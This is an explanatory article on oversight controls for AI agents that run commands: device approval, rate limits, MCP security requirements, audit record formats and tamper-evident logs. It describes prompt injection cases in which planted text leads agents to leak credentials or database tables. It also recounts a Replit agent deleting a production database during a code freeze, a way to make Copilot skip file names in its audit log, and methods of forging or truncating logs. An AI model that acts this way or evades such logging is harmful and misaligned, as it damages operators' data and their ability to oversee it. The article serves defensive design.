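# Action logs, rate limits and device approval for AI agents that run commands or reach enterprise systems

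## How an agent's command reaches a computer, and where the three controls act

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Some agents only search the web or read a calendar. Others run shell commands (typed instructions that administrators use to control a computer), change database records, send email or deploy software inside a company's systems. A tool call is a single request by an agent to use a tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, so a harmless lookup and a payment are both tool calls.

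The operator, the person or organisation that runs an agent and answers for it, can limit this power with three controls that are older than language models. Device approval requires a person to confirm a new phone or computer before it may give the agent orders. A rate limit caps the number of calls or attempts in a given period. An audit log is an ordered set of records for checking later what the agent did.

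Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and calling tools on servers. In July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A study that Surapani and colleagues cite counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and found that a growing share act on other systems.

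### From a phone to a running command

Suppose a user on a train types "clear some space on the office server" into a phone app. The phone has no connection to that server. The app sends the message to a gateway, a program that passes calls between an agent and its tools or devices and where an operator can enforce rules. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, the computer running the gateway receives the message, runs the model and routes the tool calls, while a second machine can execute the command.

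The device check happens before any text reaches the model, and it uses a digital signature. The device signs data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those data. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes a design in which every connecting device must sign a one-time value and a new device must wait for a person's approval, though connections from the gateway's own computer can skip the wait.

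An approved device receives an access token for its later connections. An access token is a string that a service issues and later accepts as proof of permission, often for a limited time and a limited set of actions. Many tokens work like cash, in that whoever holds one can use it. (The "tokens" by which AI companies meter the use of a model are something else, namely short pieces of text.)

Next, the gateway passes the request and a list of available tools to the model. The model produces a short structured message that names a tool and its arguments, such as a command that lists the largest files on a disk, but does not run the tool itself. In MCP, a connector on the model's side (the client) sends this message to the program that offers the tool (the server). The server does the work and returns a result, the client passes the result back to the model, and the model may then make another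 call. A single sentence from the user can lead to dozens of calls that the user did not type.

A rate limit should act after the model chooses a call and before the call runs. A gateway or server counts each call and refuses further calls once the count reaches the cap. Since the July 2026 revision of MCP, every call over HTTP must carry the tool's name in a header, which is separate from the request's contents, so a rate limiter can count calls without reading those contents. The same revision removed sessions, which used to link a client's requests, so a limiter now has to group requests by something else. The credential on each request is probably the best choice, because the name a client gives for itself could be false.

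The command then runs with whatever permissions the target machine grants it, and deletes files. In OpenClaw, the target machine, rather than the gateway, also enforces approvals for individual commands.

A command can be recorded at several points on its way to the target machine. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, advises developers to record at every layer which tools the model chose, with which parameters and after which prompt, and suggests centralising this work in a gateway. A gateway can record that it forwarded a deletion and what response it received, but only the target machine has direct evidence of what happened to the files. Checking such records later also requires hashes, which are short, fixed-length fingerprints that a program can compute from any piece of data. Changing even one character gives a different hash,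 and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same hash.

Surapani and colleagues compare six positions for checks between the model and the final resource. They find that the closer a check is to the resource, the more firmly it can block a call, but the less context it has about the task. A check close to the resource often has no information except whose credential arrived. A gateway sits near the middle of this range. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies one that intercepts tool calls, limits their rate and keeps an audit trail in a single component. This is convenient for the operator, but a call that reaches the tool by another route is neither rate-limited nor logged.

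### What changes when a model picks the commands

Companies have long given accounts to programs as well as to people. An ordinary script runs the same steps against the same resources, so an administrator can read it in advance and set a limit to match. An agent works out its steps while it runs, and the same request may produce different commands the next time. According to *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security and its engineering foundations, this breaks a basic assumption of software assurance, because no finite set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour when the inputs and tool combinations are new. An agent's possible actions can also grow without any change to its code. For example, an agent that a company approved for reading calendars can send email as soon as somebody connects a mail tool.

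The second difference is speed. A person pauses between commands, but an agent can issue the next call as soon as the last result arrives, at any hour. This makes it awkward to have a person confirm commands. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that people who face too many permission prompts get used to them and approve dangerous actions without checking them.

An agent also acts with credentials that belong to someone else. This creates what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of a party who has none. When a mail service receives a valid token with permission to send email, the token doesn't show what the task is, who should receive the email or who asked for it. Careless token handling also weakens the other controls. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) forbids "token passthrough", in which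 a server lets clients use tokens meant for another service without properly validating them. Clients could then bypass rate limits that depend on the token, and the server's audit trail could no longer distinguish between clients.

The last difference, which has no real counterpart in a fixed script, is that a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting text in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or a support ticket, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The Coalition for Secure AI recounts a case in which researchers showed that text in a support ticket could lead AI coding tools to expose private tables in a Supabase database, through an MCP server with direct access to the data. In June 2026 Tenet Security disclosed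 an attack through services that connect to agents over MCP. The news site Forkast put the attack's success rate at 85% across major coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex CLI. That figure describes one kind of attack and not how often agents go wrong in daily use, but it is high enough that the model's own judgement can't be treated as a sufficient barrier.

### Four sources of harm

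An outsider may gain control of the agent, for instance by connecting an unknown phone to the gateway or by stealing a token. Device approval can block the unknown phone. Unless the gateway also requires the device's signature, approval does much less against a stolen token, because the token belongs to a device that is already approved. A rate limit slows password guessing and restricts what an intruder can do per minute, and the log can show which device sent the commands. All three controls depend on the gateway being secure, because an intruder who takes it over can approve devices, lift limits and erase the log. This is one reason to keep a copy or a fingerprint of the log elsewhere.

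Prompt injection gets past all three controls rather easily. Chen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer asks an agent to summarise recent software problem reports, one of which contains hidden instructions. The agent reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outside address and deletes the project's history. The requests pass the device check because they come from the developer's own approved machine. The attack takes only three or four calls, which is below any practical rate limit. The log records a series of tool calls that look legitimate, and it may help an investigator afterwards, but it cannot undo the theft of the credentials.

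A check on whether this particular call belongs to this task can stop such an attack. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and the system grants it permission only to read the calendar. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant proposes a call to the personnel system, then an email to the outside address, and a checkpoint refuses both. It refuses them because the user never delegated these actions and the idea for them came from an untrusted source, so the refusals do not depend on recognising the planted text as malicious. The system then logs the decision and shows it to the user, who can confirm the refusal or allow the action once. The example illustrates a design and does not measure a product's performance. The result also depends on where the checkpoint sits,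 because a gateway in front of the mail service, with no information about the invitation, would have to block all outside email or let this message through.

Even without an attacker, an agent can do damage by misreading a request or repeating a failing step for hours. Rate limits, and budgets that cap the total calls, money or time for a task, address the repetition. They do not prevent a single mistaken command from deleting a database, which requires confirmation by a person or narrower permissions. Counting calls is also little help in judging their combined effect. An agent that may read calendars, locations and messages can piece together facts that no single source disclosed. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms and found none that limits this accumulation based on the original task.

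The operator may also be the source of harm. After an accident, a company could delete an embarrassing entry or rewrite it to make a user appear at fault. Device approval and rate limits are useless here because the operator administers them. The remedy is a tamper-evident log, in which later changes leave a detectable trace. An outside party holds the log's fingerprint so that the operator cannot replace the whole log unnoticed. A hash can show that an entry has not changed since the operator wrote it, and a signature can show which key signed it, but neither shows that the entry was true when written or that the person who approved a task intended everything the agent then did.

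### What MCP requires, and what it can enforce

Standards documents use the capitalised word MUST for an absolute requirement and SHOULD for a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason after weighing the consequences. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol divides its requirements and recommendations on tools as follows.

| Control | Who has to act | Status |
|---|---|---|
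| Rate limits on tool calls | Server | MUST |
| Confirmation by the user for sensitive operations | Client | SHOULD |
| A log of tool use for audit | Client | SHOULD |

Servers MUST also validate inputs, control access and sanitise outputs, and clients SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before sending the call. The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification uses stronger language on consent, saying that hosts, the applications in which the model works, "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". However, this "must" is in lower case, and the overview gives such words formal force only when they are in capitals. A developer who leaves out the confirmation prompt therefore departs from a stated principle and a recommendation but does not break a formal requirement.

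Mohiuddin goes further in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and writes that the MCP specification contains no normative security requirements at all. That is too strong, because the specification has four MUSTs for servers. The better objection is that nothing in the protocol makes a server obey them. The overview likewise says that MCP "cannot enforce" its principles of consent and safety at the protocol level.

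The software checks the protocol version but not whether a server limits the rate of tool calls. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a request that names an unsupported version of the protocol gets an error in reply. A server with no rate limit answers tool calls just as a compliant server does, so the client cannot notice the missing limit until something has gone wrong. The rate-limit requirement also specifies no number, period or unit, so a cap of a million calls a second would arguably satisfy it. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the July revision as moving critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

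Applications generally let users switch confirmation prompts off. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises organisations that cannot accept that risk to lock the setting, or to have the server ask for confirmation itself. The July rules give servers a new way to ask. A server can answer a call with a request for more input, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. Supabase plans to use this before a query that would delete data. A prompt before deletions would not have caught the support-ticket attack on its database, however, because that attack read data rather than deleting it.

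The new revision of MCP deprecates a feature called Logging, which carried diagnostic messages from a server to a client. The project now points developers to ordinary error output or to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data. This change does not affect the separate advice that clients log tool use for audit. That advice is a single line and leaves each developer to decide what a record should contain.

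## What a record of an agent's action contains and where it is captured

Two proposals specify what an entry in an agent's audit log should contain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a working prototype whose action records have eight fields. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for such records to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Both log each event as one structured entry, but they differ on how much of the action a reader should be able to see.

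### Eight fields for one deletion

In this fictitious example, an analyst, Priya Nair, asks a company's general assistant to clear old test customers out of the staging database, the copy that developers use for trials. The assistant passes the job to a database agent, which deletes 1,842 rows from the production database, where the real customer records are kept. The fields in the table are those of the Flight Recorder.

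| Field | Question it answers | Entry for this deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What did the model propose? | The tool `run_sql`, with a command to delete every row in `customers` that has no order since 2023 |
| Policy evaluation | Which rules checked the proposal, and what was the verdict? | Rule "destructive command", version 14: escalate to a person |
| Human approval | Who allowed it, when, and after reading what? | Priya Nair, 14:02:07, after the prompt "Delete inactive test customers?" |
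| Execution | What actually ran? | The same delete command, on the server `db-prod-2` |
| Effects | What changed? | 1,842 rows deleted, no error |
| Context provenance | What had the agent read, and in which environment did it act? | A clean-up guide, with its hash; environment: production |
| Code provenance | Which software acted? | Hashes of the agent program and of its database connector |
| Delegation provenance | Who asked this agent to act, and within what limits? | The general assistant, with the hash of its own log entry; limit: staging database only |

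An ordinary log line might hold only the time, the command and the number of rows. People would then argue about whether Nair approved the deletion, which Nair did. The full record shows that the approval prompt named no database and that the assistant had handed over authority for staging only. It also shows that the only rule that ran was a check for destructive commands, so no rule compared the target with that limit. The company can fix both the vague prompt and the missing comparison.

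Intent and execution match here because the command did not change on its way to the server, but they differ when something between the model and the tool alters the request. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a permission check can rewrite a tool's input, so the parameters in the decision entry may differ from those in the result entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues want the effects field to hold the observable outcome, such as the database's reply, rather than the agent's interpretation of it. They also recommend that the approval field carry a signature or token that binds the approver to the specific action, because a name in a text field is weak evidence of approval.

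The extra detail costs little storage. In the prototype a structured record took 476 bytes, against 272 for a plain log entry.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' first scenario is a real case. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. An investigator of such a case, they write, has to determine which tool call ran, which guardrail evaluated it and whether a person approved it. The record's execution, policy and approval fields contain this information, though the record would not have prevented the deletion. The policy field also shows how the freeze was enforced. If a company enforces a freeze through a software rule, the field contains the result of checking the deletion against that rule. If the freeze is only stated in the conversation, no rule evaluates the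 call, and the empty field shows that the company was relying on the model to obey.

### The IETF draft and its August version

*Agent Audit Trail*, written by Sharif alone, has no formal standing. The IETF's page for the March 2026 version lists it as an individual draft outside the organisation's publication streams. The newest version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027 unless another version replaces it.

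Each record in the August version has twelve mandatory fields. Nine of them identify the record, the session, the agent and its software version, and give the time, the type of action, its details, its outcome and a "trust level", which grades how well others can verify the agent's identity. Two more link the record to the one before it. The last, new in this version, shows whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action.

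That addition fixes a weakness in the March version, under which a developer could write every entry after the fact and still comply. Such a log is no evidence that the agent ever had to pass a policy check before acting. The August version requires the recorder to write a refusal, or a decision to refer the matter to a person, before anything runs. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, every action that changes something outside the agent needs an entry beforehand, and the draft expects another one afterwards. In Nair's case, a crash between the two entries would leave a record of an authorised deletion with no result, so an investigator would know to examine the database, whereas a log written only after the fact would have no record of the deletion.

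The recorder labels itself in the new field, and a false label breaks the rules of the format but doesn't show in the entry. Also, "success" means that the agent had permission to proceed if the entry was made before the action, but that the action worked if the entry was made afterwards. A search for successful deletions would therefore return some that never happened, unless the investigator also filters by phase.

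The larger difference from the Flight Recorder is that Sharif, for privacy, forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and allows tool parameters only as a hash. An entry for Nair's deletion would contain the name of the tool and a 64-character hash of the command, but not the table, the condition or the server. In the draft's own example, a payment agent transfers £500, and the records show the amount, the version of the payment policy and a clear result from sanctions screening, but not who received the money. Anyone who holds the original parameters can hash them and confirm a match, but nobody can recover them from the hash. Operators may keep the raw data in a separate system that refers to the record's identifier, and most of the detail about what the agent did would then be in that system. The Flight Recorder also stores full contents separately from its chain of hashes, encrypted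 if the operator wishes, but it treats them as part of the evidence. Its designers warn that if the operator loses them, the remaining hashes prove only that a log existed.

The draft has no dedicated field for the documents an agent read, the environment it acted in or the wording of an approval prompt. It is more detailed than the Flight Recorder in other places. It defines nine codes for refusal reasons and requires an agent that resumes after a crash to insert an entry documenting the gap. The Flight Recorder's eight fields seem the better base for investigating an accident, with the rule about writing entries beforehand added.

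### Does the structure help an investigator?

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on artificial logs with planted failures, comparing text search in plain logs with queries on the structured fields. Their main measure was precision, the share of returned entries that answer the question.

In a simulated prompt injection, structured queries had a precision of 1.0 on all five questions and missed no relevant entries. A text search for policy checks, however, returned 79 entries, only one of them right (a precision of 0.013), and a search for delegation returned all 13 delegation events in the log, again with one right (0.077). The gap was much smaller in a scenario where an agent acted on the wrong environment. A text search for "staging" returned two entries, one of them right.

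The most dramatic figure depends partly on how the queries were worded. The text search looked for "policy_eval" or "guardrail", which occur in many unrelated entries, while the structured query named one particular rule. A text search for that rule's name might have done far better, provided that the plain log contained it. The paper acknowledges further limits. The researchers wrote the queries themselves, the incidents were simulations, each search ran once, and a mature audit system would have been harder to outperform than plain log files. Part of the gain also comes from the query software rather than the record format.

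A more robust result is that the text search scored zero on questions about how one event had led to the next. Plain entries contain no pointers from one action to another, so better keywords would not have helped.

Real logs may also leave some of these fields empty, which makes structured queries on those fields useless, however precise. A speed test of the system replayed five recorded runs of SWE-agent, a program that repairs software. The 38 actions in those runs included no approvals or delegations.

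### Whether to keep the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. The Flight Recorder deliberately omits this reasoning and records only the action the model proposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning traces are unstable evidence because they differ between providers and between model versions. The traces also raise privacy and intellectual property questions, and a provider's contract may prohibit customers from logging them.

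In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask agent developers to log reasoning traces along with inputs, tool calls and outcomes. These traces cover how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how the material it retrieved influenced its decisions. Google's guidance, as they summarise it, asks for intermediate reasoning steps only "where feasible".

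The two camps want the record for different purposes. In Nair's case, the eight fields show that the agent had read a clean-up guide and acted on production. They do not show whether it mistook production for staging or knew the difference and went ahead. The company would respond to a mistake by making the labels clearer, but if the agent knew, it would tighten permissions or change the model. The reasoning text might show which happened, and it is the only record of a rejected plan. But it is the model's own account and may be incomplete or wrong, so it is poor evidence in a dispute about what ran.

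Many companies only partly control whether they can record the model's reasoning. Anthropic never includes the model's thinking in the transcripts it gives to compliance teams, and it redacts extended thinking from Claude Code's telemetry even when a customer chooses to log complete requests and responses. Sharif's compromise is an optional hash of the reasoning, which could later confirm that a given text is the original, but nobody can recover the reasoning from the hash if the text wasn't kept. Where the reasoning is available, it probably belongs in a separate store for diagnosis, alongside an action record that is complete without it.

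### Tying an action to a person and an agent

An action is hardest to attribute when an agent works through a person's own account. Agents on employees' computers often inherit the employee's credentials, network position and permissions, according to The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026). If the database agent had logged in as Nair, the database's log would show Nair deleting 1,842 rows, as if Nair had typed the command. An employee could then blame the agent for a deliberate deletion, or a company could blame the employee for the agent's mistake.

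A service can distinguish an agent's actions from a person's even when the agent has only that person's permissions. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Microsoft 365 records one type of event when a user opens a file directly and another when the assistant Copilot opens it for them. Services outside the agent's own company also need a way to recognise it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, signs its outgoing web requests so that a receiving site can verify that they came from that agent.

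Giving an agent its own identity means it no longer acts under a person's account, but the record may then not show who started the action. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the reference for its compliance interface, says that each cloud session belongs to either a user or an agent, never both. Scheduled tasks and sessions that start when somebody mentions Claude in a Slack channel belong to an agent, so their user field is empty. A separate field names the person who started the session, but for Slack sessions that field can be empty too. An auditor who filters the list of cloud sessions by user will not find any that belong to agents. Anthropic also warns customers not to rely on the user fields in Claude Code's telemetry to identify who mentioned Claude in Slack, because Claude works there under an identity that the whole organisation shares.

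When one agent passes work to another, the record needs a link back to the request. The Flight Recorder stores the requesting agent's identity, the scope of the authority it handed over and the hash of the entry in that agent's log where the request began. An investigator can follow that hash from the deletion to the general assistant's entry, and from there to Nair's request. If the agents belong to different companies, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signed delegation token, so that the requesting agent's company cannot later deny having given the authority. Sharif's format puts the link in the delegating agent's log, in an entry that names the agent receiving the work. Products are starting to record such links. Since version 2.1.310, Claude Code's events can include the identifiers of a subagent and the agent that launched it. Another IETF draft says that existing audit mechanisms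 often capture isolated events and do not consistently represent delegation or what the user intended.

#### Trace identifiers

Following one request through several systems requires a trace identifier, a long random value that the first program attaches to its request and each later program copies into its own log. The common web standard for tracing also gives each step its own identifier, so that software can rebuild the tree of steps from separate logs.

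When tracing is on, Claude Code puts trace values into the environment of every shell command it runs and into its web requests to MCP servers. A script that reads these values can write the trace identifier to its own log. Searching for that identifier then finds the user's prompt, the tool call and the script's database query together. Tracing is still in beta and is off by default. Companies that send model traffic through their own proxy, which are probably among those that care most about logging, have to enable the passing of trace values separately. Any program can copy or make up a trace identifier, so it helps to find related entries but does not authenticate them.

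### Four places to capture the record

A developer can record a tool call inside the agent, at the gateway, in the operating system of the computer where it runs, or at the service it changes.

| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | The prompt, the proposed call, the permission decision, work by subagents | Whatever the agent's software omits or a user switches off; what a script does after the agent starts it |
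| Gateway | Calls that pass through it, the credential, the rule applied, the reply | Calls by another route; commands on the local machine; most of the conversation |
| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections, including those of scripts | The task, the approver and the reason; changes inside a remote service |
| Target service | The change itself and the account that made it | The agent behind a borrowed account; the prompt; calls that a checkpoint refused earlier |

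#### Inside the agent and at the model's provider

Claude Code can export events from inside the agent through the monitoring standard OpenTelemetry. One event records each permission decision and whether a person, a script or the configuration made it. Another records the result of a tool call that ran. By default the export leaves out prompts and command text, so a company can see that a shell command ran for two seconds, but not which command it was.

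Even with the details switched on, two of the Flight Recorder's fields would have gaps. The decision event does not include the permission rule or setting that blocked a call. Some earlier versions sent a different event that could identify the rule's source, but Anthropic dropped it from version 2.1.312. The approval field would not always show whether a person or a policy allowed an edit. In the interactive command-line version, a person can allow file edits for the rest of a session. The event for that choice records the user as the source, but later edits under the same permission are labeled "config", as they would be under a company-wide policy.

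A settings file in a code repository can also turn off the export of a whole stream of events, unless an administrator's settings or the environment in which Claude Code starts have fixed the relevant setting. Anyone who relies on these events as an audit log should therefore lock that setting centrally.

Anthropic's Compliance API captures the same work on Anthropic's servers. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced this coverage in beta for customers on the Enterprise plan. The API rebuilds a transcript from the requests that Claude Code sends to the model, so it needs no software on the employee's computer. It returns prompts, answers, tool calls and the text of tool results. It shortens long tool inputs and results to 10,000 bytes unless the auditor asks for more. Anthropic marks assistant messages that the client supplied as history and that it could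 not match to a captured answer, so an auditor can tell verified text from text that somebody could have altered on the device.

The Hacker News reports that this coverage misses local hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points in the agent's work), local configurations and activity with models from other companies. Its article relies on data from Token Security, which sells products for governing agents and so has a commercial interest in the gaps. But Anthropic's documentation supports the central point, stating that the transcripts show what the user asked and what Claude returned, "not what occurred on the device", and that they omit the configuration of MCP servers. The transcripts also omit Claude Code sessions in the cloud, sessions through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, sessions in which a developer signs in with a separate API key instead of the company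 account, and any activity that never reaches Anthropic's servers. For businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's developer platform, the Compliance API logs administrative events such as logins but, according to Anthropic, not what the model does.

A single tool call can also hide many actions. Claude Science, Anthropic's research application, reaches outside services through code that it writes and runs, so the transcript has one entry for the code and none under the names of the services. An auditor who searches by tool name finds nothing and has to read the program. Similarly, when an agent starts a shell script, the transcript contains the command that launched it, but a log of the script's individual steps has to come from the operating system or the services it contacted.

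#### Outside the agent

Sharif allows an agent with weak or no proof of identity to write its own records but recommends an independent recorder, such as a gateway, for other agents. The gateway would sign entries with a key that the agent does not have. IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a competing draft, also separates the signer from the agent. The platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent cannot forge its own trail. This separation protects the log against a hijacked agent. Sharif also says that an independent component has no incentive to omit or alter records, but that is doubtful when the same company runs both the agent and the gateway, since the company may have such an incentive after an accident.

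Bindschaedler and colleagues state that the Flight Recorder does not aim to be complete. It protects the events that reach it. If an agent reaches a database without going through the gateway, the log stays intact but omits that access. An investigator can detect the omission only by comparing the log with a separate source.

The operating system is one such source. Security software on a computer can detect programs, files and configurations that cloud services cannot see, including what scripts and hooks do. The Hacker News adds that this software cannot connect the activity to the agent's owner, purpose or permissions. Hundreds of file operations under Nair's user name would look much the same whether they came from Nair, an agent or an ordinary installer.

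In the example, the target service is the database, and only the database can confirm from its own state that 1,842 rows are gone. But it received only a valid credential and a valid command, so it has no record of the clean-up guide, the vague prompt or the limit to staging. A complete record of the deletion would combine the intent and delegation from the agents, the policy verdict from the gateway and the effect from the database, linked by a trace identifier. A deletion in the database's log with no matching call in the gateway's log would then be a warning that something had bypassed the gateway.

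### When Copilot's log left out the file

These gaps can occur even when one vendor controls both the agent and the service, as happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving the expected trace in the audit log. Korman found that a user could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its answer. An employee preparing to leave for a competitor could have used this to read documents unnoticed. It could also happen by accident, and Korman came across it while testing a product that depended on the log.

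Accounts differ on what was missing. Pistachio describes the audit log as empty, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* refers to access without any log entry. heise online's *AI assistant* reports an empty entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an event that lacked the file name. The last two accounts are consistent with each other and probably the most accurate. Copilot recorded that an interaction took place but not which document it had used, which is nearly as bad as no entry for somebody investigating a leak.

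There is good evidence that the flaw existed. Korman published examples of the expected and the faulty behaviour. Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem about a year earlier. According to Pistachio, Microsoft classified it as "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August 2025. The cause is less certain. Since the file's name disappeared with the link, Copilot may have built the log entry from the references in its answer rather than the files it had opened. If so, the design error was basing the record on the agent's output when the file store had direct evidence of the access.

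Office 365 for IT Pros tested the repair by asking Copilot to find and summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. This time the audit record included the names of the files Copilot had consulted. This single test supports the claim of a fix, but other phrasings might still fail.

Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers. A company that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 may therefore have audit records with missing file names and no indication of which records are affected.

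## How a log is made to reveal tampering

A tamper-evident log is meant to reveal when somebody changes an entry that was correct when written. It doesn't address faults like those in Copilot's entries, where Microsoft's software left out file names from the start. The usual starting point is a hash chain, a log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one.

### A chain of three entries

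The hashes in this example are invented and only four characters long. The Flight Recorder and Sharif's format both use SHA-256, a method whose hashes are 64 characters long when written out.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The general assistant hands the job to the database agent; limit: staging | none | 3fa9 |
| 2 | The database agent deletes 1,842 rows on `db-prod-2` | 3fa9 | c27e |
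| 3 | The general assistant tells Nair that the job is done | c27e | 81d4 |

A checker computes the hash of each entry and compares it with the hash stored in the next one. Suppose somebody changes the server in entry 2 to `db-staging-1`. The hash of entry 2 is now 5b06, but entry 3 still contains c27e, so the comparison fails. The link between entries 1 and 2 holds because entry 1 has not changed. The mismatch shows where the break is, but not who caused it or which entry changed, since altering the hash stored in entry 3 would produce the same result.

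No entry follows entry 3, so no other entry contains its hash, and somebody can edit or delete it without making any remaining comparison fail. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, states that a valid chain cut short at any point is still a valid chain. Without entries 2 and 3, the log would show that the assistant handed over a job and that nothing happened afterward. Researchers call removing the newest entries a truncation attack, a name that *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) credits to Ma and Tsudik. To detect it, a checker needs the number of entries and the hash of the newest one (the head hash), both from outside the log.

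Sharif's format ends each session with a closing entry that contains the number of records and a combined hash of the earlier ones. This entry helps if it is present, but an attacker can remove it too because it is the last in the chain. The session then looks as if the agent had crashed. Sharif therefore recommends storing the combined hash in a separate system.

A forger can easily hide the edit to entry 2 by replacing c27e in entry 3 with 5b06, which makes the chain consistent again. In a longer log, the forger has to repeat this for every later entry, but at the Flight Recorder prototype's speed of about 48 microseconds per entry, a program could rebuild 10,000 entries in half a second. A plain hash chain therefore detects accidents and careless edits, but not a forger who can rewrite everything from the altered entry onwards.

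### Keys, write-once storage and copies elsewhere

One remedy is a keyed hash, which is computed with a secret key. A forger without the key cannot produce valid hashes for altered entries. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain on logs of ten entries. The test program changed a field, removed a middle entry, swapped the first two entries, replaced a hash with random characters, or forged an entry and copied its hash into the next one. It ran each attack 100 times, and the checker detected all 500. This result was almost guaranteed because the program did not have the key. None of the attacks removed the last entry, which is harder to detect. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) addresses such truncation with a checkpoint that authenticates both the chain's hash and its length, so a shortened log fails the check. Entries written after the latest checkpoint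 remain unprotected.

Anyone who can check a log protected by keyed hashes can also forge it, because both tasks need the same secret. *EmLog* (2017) describes earlier systems that added public-key cryptography so that third parties could check entries without the secret. Sharif's format allows a digital signature on each record, which takes an estimated one to two milliseconds. An auditor then needs only the public key to check the signatures. But the holder of the private key can alter the log and sign it again, and in many companies that holder is the operator.

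Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, dealt with intruders in the late 1990s by changing the key after every entry. The logging machine shares a starting key, A₀, with a trusted computer elsewhere. It authenticates entry number j, together with the chain up to that point, using the key A_j. It then computes the next key as

A_{j+1} = H(A_j),

where H is a hash function, and erases A_j. Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds key A₅₀₁ but cannot work out any earlier key. The trusted computer can, because it has A₀. The intruder can still delete old entries but cannot write valid replacements, and the trusted computer will discover the gap when it next receives the log.

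*waxseal*, an open-source Python library, applies this method to agent logs. According to its documentation, Python cannot reliably wipe a key from memory, so an intruder might find an old key there. The method also gives little protection against a dishonest operator, who could keep a copy of A₀, compute all the later keys and rebuild the log.

Schneier and Kelsey also point out that once an attacker controls the logging machine, no security measure can protect the entries written from then on, because the machine will write whatever the attacker wants. Later designs, including the Flight Recorder, accept this limit. If an intruder took over the gateway in Nair's company at 14:00, they could make it delete the table at 14:02 and log a harmless query instead. The false entry would have a correct hash and a valid signature. Cryptography can at most protect the entries from before 14:00.

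Even for those earlier entries, it can only reveal a deletion. Preventing one requires storage that does not allow erasure, such as Schneier and Kelsey's examples of writable CDs, write-once disks and paper printouts. Today a company can get much the same effect from cloud storage that blocks changes to a file, or its deletion, for a fixed period. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, gives operators the current head hash to keep in such storage.

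The simplest protection is to send each entry to another machine as soon as it is written. Schneier and Kelsey say that their evolving keys are unnecessary with a reliable, permanent connection to a trusted machine. Many agents already reach their model over a network, so most companies can probably do this. An off-host copy also preserves the original content, while a hash only shows that the content has changed.

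*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log under the operator's own control still requires people to trust the operator. Sharif suggests keeping one store that the operator can search and a second, append-only store run by a compliance team or outside auditor, and comparing the two hourly or daily. In a smaller version, the outside party acts as a witness and holds only the entry count and the head hash. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source recorder built around this idea, whose developer, Brian Kuan, intends to fund the work by running such a witness service. Without a witness, Zorz writes, an operator could delete a day of embarrassing entries, reseal the chain and present a consistent file.

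### Proving one entry without showing the rest

To check a hash chain, an auditor needs every entry, or at least every entry's hash. This is awkward when a customer wants proof that a log of millions of actions includes one particular deletion. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, makes the proof much shorter.

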